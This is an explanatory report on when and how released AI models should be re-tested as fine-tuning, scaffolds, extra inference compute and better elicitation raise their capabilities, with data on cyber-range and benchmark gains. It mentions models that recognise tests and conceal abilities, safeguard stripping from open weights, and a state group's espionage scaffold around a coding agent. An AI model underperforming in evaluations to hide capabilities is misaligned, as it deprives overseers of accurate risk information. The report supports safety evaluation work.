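# Re-evaluation duties for deployed AI models whose capabilities grow after release

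## Why can the safety evaluation of a released AI model go out of date?

A re-evaluation duty is an obligation to test a released AI model again, and to reconsider the decision to offer it, when a set event occurs or a set time has passed. The event, date or finding that starts the duty is its trigger. Such a duty is needed because developers base the decision to release their most capable models largely on tests for dangerous abilities. The results apply to the model as tested, with the tools and know-how available at the time, and the same model may be able to do much more some months later.

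A model's test score can rise after release without any further training, as a case from July 2026 shows. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out by trying things. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under the benchmark's official software. OpenAI's staff then switched on two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised a long history instead of dropping the oldest part, as the official software had done. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the new score as 38.3%, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number. Puzzle games are harmless, but the mechanism isn't specific to them, so a test of whether a model can break into a computer network could come out too low for the same reason.

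### From training to release

A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions instead of doing a single job. Its development begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds a huge amount of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between them to improve the output. Those strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by over 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in this process.

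The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data or tasks, such as worked examples from one profession or mathematics problems with rewards for right answers. Engineers usually also build a scaffold around the finished model, which is software that gives it tools, memory, plans or repeated attempts at a task. Inference is the use of a trained model, and inference compute is the computation this requires. Recent "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the same weights can often solve harder problems if the user runs them for longer. Fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and extra inference compute are all enhancements, meaning that they increase what a trained model can do without a new large training run.

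Testers evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before release. They check, for example, whether it could help a novice make progress towards a biological weapon, or find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and they compare the results with a level of capability that the developer has judged dangerous. Many developers publish these levels, and what they will do if a model reaches them, in a policy called a safety framework. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The companies that build the models do much of the testing internally, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

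A test can only show the abilities that testers manage to draw out of a model, a process called elicitation. Under-elicitation is testing that misses some of what the model can do and so reports too low a capability. Because of under-elicitation, and because enhancements keep arriving, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) suggested in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that protective measures start at a capability level below the one thought hazardous, leaving a safety margin between the two. How long a given margin lasts depends on how fast enhancements arrive.

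### Three ways for a result to go stale

The simplest reason is that the developer changes the model. A chatbot may be better at chemistry on Monday than it was on Friday, under the same name, because the company trained it further over the weekend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats continual fine-tuning after release as ordinary maintenance. It keeps a model current without a second pre-training run, and capabilities accumulate over successive rounds. Each round also produces new weights that did not exist at the time of the original test. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the general point that testers evaluate one specific artifact, and their finding does not carry over to versions derived from it. The same is true when a downstream modifier, someone other than the original developer, makes the change.

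The weights can also stay exactly as they were while their surroundings change. An accountant answering from memory and the same accountant with the files, a calculator and a free afternoon are one person with very different output. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, writing from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, separate gains of this kind by their source:

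- more computation at the time of use;
- better systems around the model, such as scaffolds and tools;
- special assets that the original testers did not have.

One example of a better system is Google's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and became the first agent of its type to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. A special asset might be a government's secret file of undisclosed vulnerabilities. The developer's testers never had that file, so however diligent they were, they could not have measured what the model does with it.

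In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on its puzzle benchmark at several levels of reasoning effort. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum, both with the benchmark's standard software. With reasoning switched off the score was 35.2%, so scores did not rise steadily with reasoning effort. At maximum effort, but with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, the score was 98.6%. These results come from one round of testing and don't measure growth over time, but they show how much a model's score depends on the software around it, which outsiders keep improving after release.

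In the remaining case, the weights and the users' equipment stay the same, but testers get better at eliciting abilities the model already had. The classic example is telling a language model to think "step by step", which Davidson and colleagues count among the enhancements that need no fine-tuning. GPT-5.6 Sol's jump on the puzzles arguably belongs here too. OpenAI's own products, ChatGPT and Codex, already ran with both settings on, so customers had the stronger version from the start, while the original test measured a weaker one. Elicitation may also be getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed before release. A second evaluation may also lower an estimate, since benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

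The borders between these cases are not sharp. For example, thinking step by step makes a model compute for longer, so it could also be classed as changed surroundings. For someone drafting a rule, it matters more whether there is an identifiable event. Suppose a rule requires a new test whenever the model is substantially changed. When the developer trains the model further, there is a date, a responsible company and a new file of weights. When a hobbyist publishes a better scaffold, the weights stay the same and the developer may never have heard of the hobbyist. When a researcher finds a better way of prompting, perhaps while working on a competitor's model, the original model has not changed at all. The rule requires no new test in the last two cases, although the danger may have grown as much as in the first.

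Broader wording helps somewhat. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, proposes that developers re-test the affected parts after any material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use and agent capabilities, or mode of release. This covers new tools from the developer but, on a natural reading, not a scaffold built by someone else or a discovery about prompting. Goemans and colleagues go further and propose that developers monitor agent leaderboards, code repositories and research papers, and re-assess deployed models when a new technique appears.

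Developers try to anticipate this. In one safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer promises to test models with the tools and scaffolding "in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. This is sensible, but such a test covers only the tools available when it is run, so it can go out of date as new ones appear.

A serious objection to re-evaluating a model whenever it gains a new tool is that most new tools do not affect its safety. Goemans and colleagues say that most systems built on frontier models leave the safety picture unchanged. They also report the argument that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Big Sleep and similar successes did use models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if this limit stays fixed, more people can reach dangerous results as accessible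 capability rises. That seems right, but it supports re-evaluation after only some changes. Repeating the evaluation for every new browser plug-in would exhaust the testers and produce very little information.

### Re-evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring

Re-evaluation is easy to confuse with incident reporting and usage monitoring. Incident reporting means telling an authority or the public that something has gone wrong. Usage monitoring means watching what people and the model do, for instance by scanning requests for signs that someone is preparing an attack. Both depend on events, but a capability that nobody has yet used for harm leaves no incident to report and may leave nothing unusual in the logs. Re-evaluation means testing what a determined user could get the model to do, then reconsidering the decision to release it. A company could report every incident on time and still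 be relying on a capability test that is a year old.

Monitoring and re-evaluation can support each other. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model, then in limited internal use, with unwanted behaviour that the company had not detected in its evaluations before deployment. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, monitoring revealed the problem. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had observed, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under continued monitoring. Re-evaluation gave OpenAI grounds for restoring access. The company could follow these steps because it had the model on its own servers.

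### What a bad result can lead to

If a second evaluation finds problems, the developer's options depend on whether the model is hosted, meaning that users reach it only through its provider's servers, or open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters.

The provider of a hosted model can quickly add safeguards, restrict access, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and the related Mythos 5 because of a suspected way around the safeguards. The company could not reliably separate foreign users from the rest, so it switched both models off for everyone. By 9:59 p.m. requests were returning error messages, according to *Grounded*, from the newsletter AI Central. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back,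 and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) reports that access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. The order was not based on a new capability test, so the episode shows what hosting makes possible but is not an example of re-evaluation. It also shows that withdrawing a model can cut off users who have nothing to do with the stated concern.

When a model's weights are open, the developer cannot see the machines that hold copies, and the people who have those copies can strip out the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites research in which a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing were enough to do this. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones by risk and consider what happens if an open model turns out to be red after release. They say the response then has to shift to the "ecosystem", meaning those who host copies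 of the model, build on it or defend against its misuse. Sharing early warnings and watching publicly hosted derivatives can help at the margin, but they cannot undo the original release.

For open-weight models, the test before release matters most. Tse and colleagues would judge such a model by the greatest capability a well-resourced outsider could get from it through fine-tuning, and would treat it as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted model. They also favour release in stages, which leaves more time to decide whether to release the weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider public through hosted access, and only then as downloadable weights. A later evaluation of an open model can still warn defenders and inform the decision about its successor, but it cannot undo the release.

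The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, can spread capabilities even from closed models. Models trained this way can still be used after the host turns off the original.

### Why rules count training compute

Many existing rules take none of this into account and instead base their coverage on the number of operations used in training, as the EU's AI Act does with its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives several good reasons for this choice: performance has risen fairly predictably with training compute, and compute can be measured, detected and withheld, and depends on a concentrated supply of chips. A developer can also estimate the total before the run begins, when there is no model to test. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds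 of millions of dollars, so few firms do it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that regulators can therefore use a threshold to cover the few potentially dangerous systems and leave the great majority of models alone.

A model's training compute barely changes after release. Fine-tuning typically adds less than 1%, according to Davidson and colleagues (2023), and a scaffold or a longer run at the time of use adds nothing. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that all of them base their obligations on training compute and none on inference compute. A model above the threshold therefore stays covered, but its training compute doesn't show when it needs to be tested again. A model below the threshold may never be covered, even if enough inference compute would make it as capable as models that are. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI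 Governance* cautions that many techniques stop benefiting from more computation past a certain point, though it judged in early 2025 that laboratories were quickly pushing that point back.

*Beyond Training* concludes that training-compute thresholds remain useful as an early screen but do not govern what happens after training. This is a fair conclusion. A regulator can use training compute to decide which models to examine first, but something else has to prompt a new evaluation later. The person best placed to notice that one is needed may be an outsider who is using a new scaffold and has no duty to anyone. This leaves open what should trigger a new evaluation and who must carry it out.

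## How much more capable can a model become after release?

Re-evaluating a model costs money and takes up scarce experts' time, so how often a rule should require it depends on how much more capable models become after release. Last year's evaluation is adequate if a new scaffold typically adds two points to a test score, but it is a poor guide to a model's current capabilities if a scaffold adds as much as a new generation of models would.

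### Expressing gains as training compute

The usual unit for these gains comes from Davidson and colleagues, who reviewed fourteen examples of enhancements in December 2023. Test scores don't share a scale, so ten extra points in mathematics may be a much bigger or smaller advance than ten extra points in a general-knowledge quiz. They therefore measured each enhancement by how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without it.

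To calculate an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain (CEG), an evaluator tests a model trained with C operations, adds the enhancement, and repeats the test. The evaluator then estimates C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the second score. The CEG is C′/C. A CEG of 5 means that the enhanced model does as well on that test as an unenhanced model trained with five times the compute.

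One of the paper's examples uses two sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on mathematical word problems. The small version wrote 100 candidate solutions to each problem, and a copy of it, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. The small version then outscored the largest one, which had only ordinary fine-tuning. The largest version took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the CEG was at least 26. Fine-tuning the copy used about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer now needed about 200 times as much inference compute.

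Most of the enhancements had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning sometimes cost less than 0.01% as much as the original training run, though it cost about 10% as much for one model that learned from a large set of carefully cleaned scientific papers. Some enhancements did not make the model more expensive to run.

A CEG of 20 usually applies to a narrow skill rather than to the model as a whole. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a CEG above 20 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. It showed no significant improvement at translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

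The method can also produce absurdly large numbers. When extra training compute hardly raises the score on a test, almost any improvement from an enhancement becomes an enormous multiplier. For one mathematics benchmark, a curve fitted to the scores gave a CEG of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues conceded that some of the figures they obtained this way seemed implausibly high. They ran no experiments and relied on published results, whose authors had some incentive to pick tests on which their technique did well. When they used data from more recent models to recalculate the gain from step-by-step reasoning, it was much lower.

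A CEG is also specific to models of a particular size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) deals with training methods, not enhancements after release, but its mathematics applies here. It replaces the single multiplier with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with C/f(C) operations performs as well as the old method with C. If f changes with C, a multiplier measured on a small model cannot simply be applied to a large one. Most of the measurements in the 2023 review come from models far smaller than today's.

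One also cannot multiply the gains from several enhancements to get their combined effect. For example, AlphaCode's developers added six techniques, one after another, to a programming model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the six accounted for essentially all of the improvement, and the score fell slightly after three of the others. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish as enhancements accumulate, but they had too little data to say how fast.

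Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is hardest to apply to agents, which are scaffolded models that carry out tasks over many steps. A bare language model cannot browse the web or run code, so often no amount of extra training compute would let it match an agent, and CEG can't be calculated. The measure therefore leaves out many of the enhancements that matter most for dangerous uses. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to turn the 2023 figures into a rate of improvement over time, but their estimates were very rough and they concluded that the data were insufficient. They recommended studying performance on tests of dangerous capabilities directly instead of relying on CEG. That seems right for a re-evaluation duty, because a regulator needs to know whether a model has crossed a stated danger level, and a multiplier from a mathematics test can't show that.

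### Inference, systems and asset gains

In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues named the three sources of improvement described earlier *inference gain* (more computation), *systems gain* (better scaffolds and tools) and *asset gain* (special resources). These terms make the more recent work easier to follow. All three gains normally leave the model's weights unchanged. The exception is fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, which Goemans and colleagues count as systems gain.

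Their examples of inference gain show weaker models catching up with stronger ones. A technique that generates many lines of reasoning and repeatedly combines them raised a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, to the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2, also open-weight, beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. These are only benchmark results, but they matter for safety because an open-weight model that looked well behind the frontier at release may not stay behind.

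Asset gain is the least understood of the three. The assets are secret or restricted, so outsiders cannot measure what they add. Goemans and colleagues suggest that the gain could be large, citing Davidson and colleagues for specialised data worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. That figure is weak support because the closest match in the 2023 review, an estimate of 1,700 for the model fine-tuned on cleaned scientific papers, comes from the same curve-fitting that produced the 1.2 million. Nobody seems to have published a measurement with a truly restricted asset.

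### More computation for the same model

Inference gain is much easier to study, since an evaluator can hold everything else fixed and change one number. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues did this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks with one simple scaffold. Each attempt could use several million tokens. The scaffold summarised the history when it grew too long, and the models could submit answers repeatedly.

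The table compares results at the usual published token budget with results at the largest budget in the study. Gains are averaged across the models and given in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where they are in points on its own scale. The number after the ± sign is the spread.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget | Largest budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
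| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | tasks at a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | clinical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two software benchmarks look flat mainly because evaluators already run them with generous budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* instead starts from 1 million tokens and reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks by 10 million. By contrast, HealthBench scores barely improved even with a budget more than 600 times the usual one. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak.

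There are reasons to discount the larger gains. The FrontierMath result rests on twelve problems, and the spread between models was nearly as wide as the gain. A model also got credit if any of its submissions was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. Someone asking a medical question usually cannot tell which of ten answers is right, whereas an attacker trying to break into a computer can often tell whether the break-in worked.

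This makes the results on hacking, which also bear directly on a dangerous capability, more worrying than those on mathematics. McFadyen and colleagues included data from capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a test system. All ten models that AISI tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed a limit of at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them, so an evaluation with a lower limit would have recorded them as tasks no model could solve.

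AISI also expresses these results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, the horizon was around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and around 4 hours with 50 million, a sixfold increase available to anyone with a larger budget. For models at the current frontier, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less secure because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026.

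AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. A fixed token budget therefore runs out first on the hardest tasks, which are the ones a safety evaluation most needs to measure. AISI knows its own 2.5-million-token limit has this problem, but keeps the limit constant so that it can compare successive models. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the testing company Irregular, had already concluded that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

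Whether any of this counts as a gain after release depends on prices. If users could afford 50 million tokens per task on release day, the original test missed an existing ability, which is under-elicitation. If they could not, and the price per token falls later, the model's surroundings have changed and the same ability becomes available to more people.

### Better software around the same model

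The most dramatic result comes from September 2026, when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its puzzle games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. On the same day, it reached 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning.

With OpenAI's features, the score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% whatever the reasoning setting, which had made a large difference with the standard software. The best result with these features also cost less than the best result with the standard software, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A similar change that OpenAI made for GPT-5.6 Sol in July cut the number of tokens the model wrote to about a sixth. An enhancement therefore doesn't necessarily increase the use of computing power.

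The gap between Astra's scores comes from the setup around the model. OpenAI had these features from the start and would presumably have used them when testing its own model. The benchmark consists of closed, rule-bound games and doesn't test dangerous capabilities.

A model can also build some of the software itself. In another ARC Prize test, from an outside partner called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together and does not compare them with human scores, because the human players had no such tools.

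Outsiders have done the same for models they did not train. The company Poetiq built a system on top of existing models for ARC-AGI-2, the previous set of ARC Prize puzzles. Goemans and colleagues cite this as a sign that a model's developer may not find the best scaffold before release. This is a systems gain on a benchmark, and because the scaffold appeared after the original test, it is a true case of a released model's surroundings changing.

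*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) kept one small model, GPT-5.4-mini, fixed and varied which model wrote its scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini improved somewhat with scaffolds it wrote itself, but scaffolds from stronger models produced by far the largest gains. Scaffolds from different models also corrected partly different mistakes, which suggests that combining their ideas could bring further gains. If this holds more widely, an old model could improve every time a new one comes out, without any change to its weights.

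The study's results should be interpreted cautiously because the strongest scaffolds used ordinary code to solve part of the benchmark by exploiting its regularities. Such a scaffold might be useless on a messier task. The study also tested reasoning, not dangerous capabilities, so we don't yet know whether a frontier model could write a scaffold that lets an old model carry out serious cyberattacks.

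Outsiders have built a scaffold for harmful ends in at least one real case. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it for cyber espionage. The dangerous capability came from a change in the model's surroundings that the developer did not make. We can't tell from this case how large the gain was, because no one has published a comparison with what the same attackers could have done using the model alone.

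### New weights under the same name

The evidence so far comes from cases in which the weights did not change. They did change in a case involving Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. AISI tests such models on simulated company networks, including "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to complete and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps.

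AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the weights saved later in training. In May 2026 AISI reported that this checkpoint completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model release.

The doubling from 3 to 6 is limited evidence of greater capability. If two checkpoints were equally good and each succeeded a little under half the time, ten attempts with each would produce a gap of three or more in roughly a quarter of comparisons. The success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. The test networks are also small and undefended, and the attacker starts inside them.

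This is also not strictly a gain after release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the weaker version, which had 3 successes, was an early internal checkpoint, and that Anthropic released the stronger April version to the participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for selected partners. The case shows the first way an evaluation can go stale, which is that the developer changes the model, and it concerns a dangerous capability. It also shows how easily this happens, since Epoch AI found that some people had judged Mythos Preview to be no better than GPT-5.5 because their comparisons used the early version.

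### Does the underlying model set the ceiling?

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still object, as mentioned earlier, that the underlying model limits what any enhancement can achieve. If so, testing each new model properly would be enough, and retesting old ones would be mostly wasted effort.

Quite a lot of evidence supports part of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on "The Last Ones" well before it had used 100 million tokens, apparently because it could get no further. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the AISI study levelled off earlier than the newer ones. Davidson and colleagues similarly noted in 2023 that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% with its better settings, whereas the newer Astra scored 62.7% with the plain software. The two figures come from different sets of games, so the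 comparison is loose, but here a new model seems to have raised the score more than a much better scaffold did.

On the other side, *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (October 2026) tested whether a model can learn to do without its scaffold. The researchers trained "student" models to reproduce what a "teacher" model achieved with a scaffold. Students of the same size stayed below their teachers, although larger students, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also offers a mathematical explanation. Some problems, such as finding whether a route exists between two points in a network, can be solved by a step-by-step search. On the widely held but unproven assumption that NL ⊄ TC⁰ (roughly, that circuits of fixed depth cannot solve every problem of this kind), a scaffold that carries out the search can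 do things that a model with only a short chain of reasoning cannot. A scaffold can therefore sometimes raise the limit on what a model can do, though the result about larger students confirms that the size of the underlying model also matters.

Goemans and colleagues don't dispute the ceiling. Their reply is about how many people can get near it, and they want to keep controls on models and add other measures. The Qwen and DeepSeek results fit their argument reasonably well, but these are benchmark results, and a small model that matches a larger one at mathematics may still lack the knowledge needed to do serious harm.

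A limit on a model's capabilities is reassuring only if the original evaluation came close to it, and AISI's hacking results suggest that ordinary evaluations often don't. The model whose horizon went from 40 minutes to 4 hours had the same limit at both budgets, so an evaluator who stopped at the smaller one would have underestimated its horizon by a factor of six. Both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores were likewise within its limit, whatever that is.

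The sceptic's evidence is more useful for deciding which models to test again. In AISI's studies, newer models usually gained more from extra computation than older ones, so strong recent models are the most likely to have abilities that their first evaluations missed. A model that has clearly levelled off on the relevant tasks can probably wait longer for its next test. It should still be tested again eventually, because the AISI models levelled off with one simple scaffold, and *AI4AI at Test-Time* suggests that a newer model might write them a better one.

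## How long does an evaluation stay valid?

A developer can guard against capability gains after release by leaving a safety margin or by retesting the model before the gains become large. A wider margin allows less frequent retesting, but it also means delaying or restricting some models that would never have become dangerous. With a narrower margin, the developer relies more on retesting and may discover a problem only after the public already has the model.

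### How long a margin lasts

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Let M be the margin in compute-equivalent terms, so that the model would need M times its training compute to reach the danger level. Let D be the number of months in which enhancements double what people can get out of the model, measured on the same scale. After t months the gain is 2^(t/D), and the margin runs out when the gain equals M:

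t = D × log₂(M)

With M = 6 and D = 4, the margin lasts about 10 months. The value of M has some basis in practice, since a commenter on the forum post *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* guessed that Anthropic's warning line was at least that far below its danger line.

Now suppose that the model was already twice as capable as the first test suggested. The true margin was then 3, which lasts about 6 months. Underestimating capability by a factor of 2 always shortens that period by one doubling time, which is 4 months here, however wide the margin was.

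The same formula gives the margin that a testing schedule requires. For a test every six months, the margin must be at least 2^(6/D), or about 2.8 when D is 4. The model usually stays available during testing, so if a decision comes two months after the test starts, the margin must cover eight months, which requires at least 4. If the previous test may also have missed a factor of 2, the requirement rises to 8, and a margin of 6 is no longer enough for a six-month schedule. Long intervals quickly become impractical, because even without these allowances a yearly test needs a margin of 8 and a test every two years needs one of 64.

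A margin also makes a bad second result easier to handle. The forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes an older version of that policy. Under that version, if Anthropic found that it had under-elicited a released model, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses. Because of the margin, it expected that in most cases it would not have to withdraw the model.

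### Where the formula fails

The formula holds only if capability grows smoothly, but enhancements arrive irregularly. Some of the single enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 20, equivalent to more than 17 months of growth with a doubling time of four months. If one new scaffold produces a gain that large, a margin of 6 disappears the day someone publishes the code, and a test scheduled for five months later comes too late. A rule therefore needs to trigger re-evaluation after such events as well as on set dates.

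The growth rate can change too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares models released since 2023 and finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capabilities and a trend roughly two to three times as fast. This evidence concerns new models rather than improvements to old ones, but it gives little reason to expect D to stay constant.

The formula also puts all capabilities on one scale, whereas a danger level usually concerns a single field, such as biology or hacking. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, shows how much an average can hide. Fine-tuning a model on examples of people following instructions improved its results on instruction-following tests by more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would. The gain was equivalent to a more than 130-fold increase on some other language tests, and there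 was no gain on many others. The paper's estimate for an average task is 30-fold, which would mislead a regulator about almost any particular task. If attainable capability in hacking doubles every two months, a margin of 6 lasts about five months there, even if the average doubling time across all tasks is four months.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it lets gains continue forever. Lifland and colleagues point out that practically no enhancement could make GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019, as good at competitive programming as GPT-4.

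### Why tests miss abilities

A missed factor of 2 is a plausible assumption. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in a software benchmark with a deliberately simple scaffold. The best public scaffold using the same model solved 62.2%. Some of that difference would not carry over to other work, because the best scaffolds often include knowledge about the benchmark. They also tend to use more inference compute, and AISI's hacking results have already shown how much a small token budget can understate a model's capabilities.

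Another cause is that most developers don't fine-tune their models to test for dangerous abilities. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that they should train special versions of a model to see how capable it can become at one dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon. The writer adds that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

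Safeguards can also lower a result, because testers can't measure what a model knows when it refuses to answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) therefore recommends testing models without safeguards that suppress their abilities.

The hardest case is a model that recognises a test and performs worse in it than it could. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, warned that a future model might be aware enough to conceal its capabilities under some kinds of testing. Fine-tuning is a partial remedy, because training a model on good answers may bring out an ability that it does not show when simply asked. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, this can fail if the model does best with strategies that no human would use, so that imitating human demonstrations holds it back, or if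 the training needs more examples than the testers have. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", which seems fair.

If testers repeat the original test with the same scaffold, budget and prompts on unchanged weights, they will get roughly the original score and learn nothing about the model's gains since release. A re-evaluation duty therefore has to require current methods.

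### How hard should testers try?

A rule has to specify when testers may stop trying to improve a model's performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says there will always be some way to improve performance on a task, and calls the right amount of effort an open question.

A rule could require a measurement of the most that a model could ever do, but in practice nobody can make one. In principle, the result would never go out of date and would need no safety margin, because it would already include every future enhancement. Goemans and colleagues describe this ceiling as an increasingly elusive target and report that developers are instead starting to ask what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time.

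To use this standard, testers have to describe the actor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes six attributes, drawn from existing analyses of cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time horizon

Several of these correspond directly to test settings. For example, money limits how many tokens and how much fine-tuning testers may use, and technical sophistication determines how elaborate a scaffold they should build.

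Anthropic's 2023 policy had a simpler version, which counted a model as dangerous if it reached the danger level either immediately or with the best known enhancements that cost less than 1% as much as its training. For a model that cost $300 million to train, the limit is $3 million, more than most criminals would spend. This limit is a definite number that someone else can check, unlike a promise to match "motivated" attackers.

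Developers are often vaguer. One developer promises in its safety framework to extrapolate from the resources used in elicitation to those available to the relevant actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the framework 75% on this point, and noted that the developer did not say what resources it assumed or how much compute it would use for fine-tuning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell when the assumption no longer holds.

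It would be safer to spend more effort than any likely attacker would, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, because the same experts could be improving safeguards.

The actor-based standard seems the better choice, mainly because testers can carry it out. It also suggests a date for the next test. Suppose testers find that a criminal group with $100,000 could not build a working attack within six months. The finding doesn't cover the seventh month, and it becomes less reliable sooner if computing gets cheaper or someone publishes a better scaffold, which the group can copy for free. The standard works less well for open-weight models, because an attacker who has the weights can keep trying for as long as the model is useful. Testers would then have to assume a very long period, which makes the two standards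 nearly the same.

### Can anyone forecast the gains?

The margin formula requires a doubling time. The main attempt to estimate one is the SaferAI work that Lifland and colleagues published in March 2024. They listed enhancements published between 2020 and 2023, guessed how much each was worth on an average task, and grouped them into tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing between solutions, and better training data.

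To combine the groups, they sorted the total gains from largest to smallest and gave each a smaller exponent than the one before:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^k × C₂^(k²) × …

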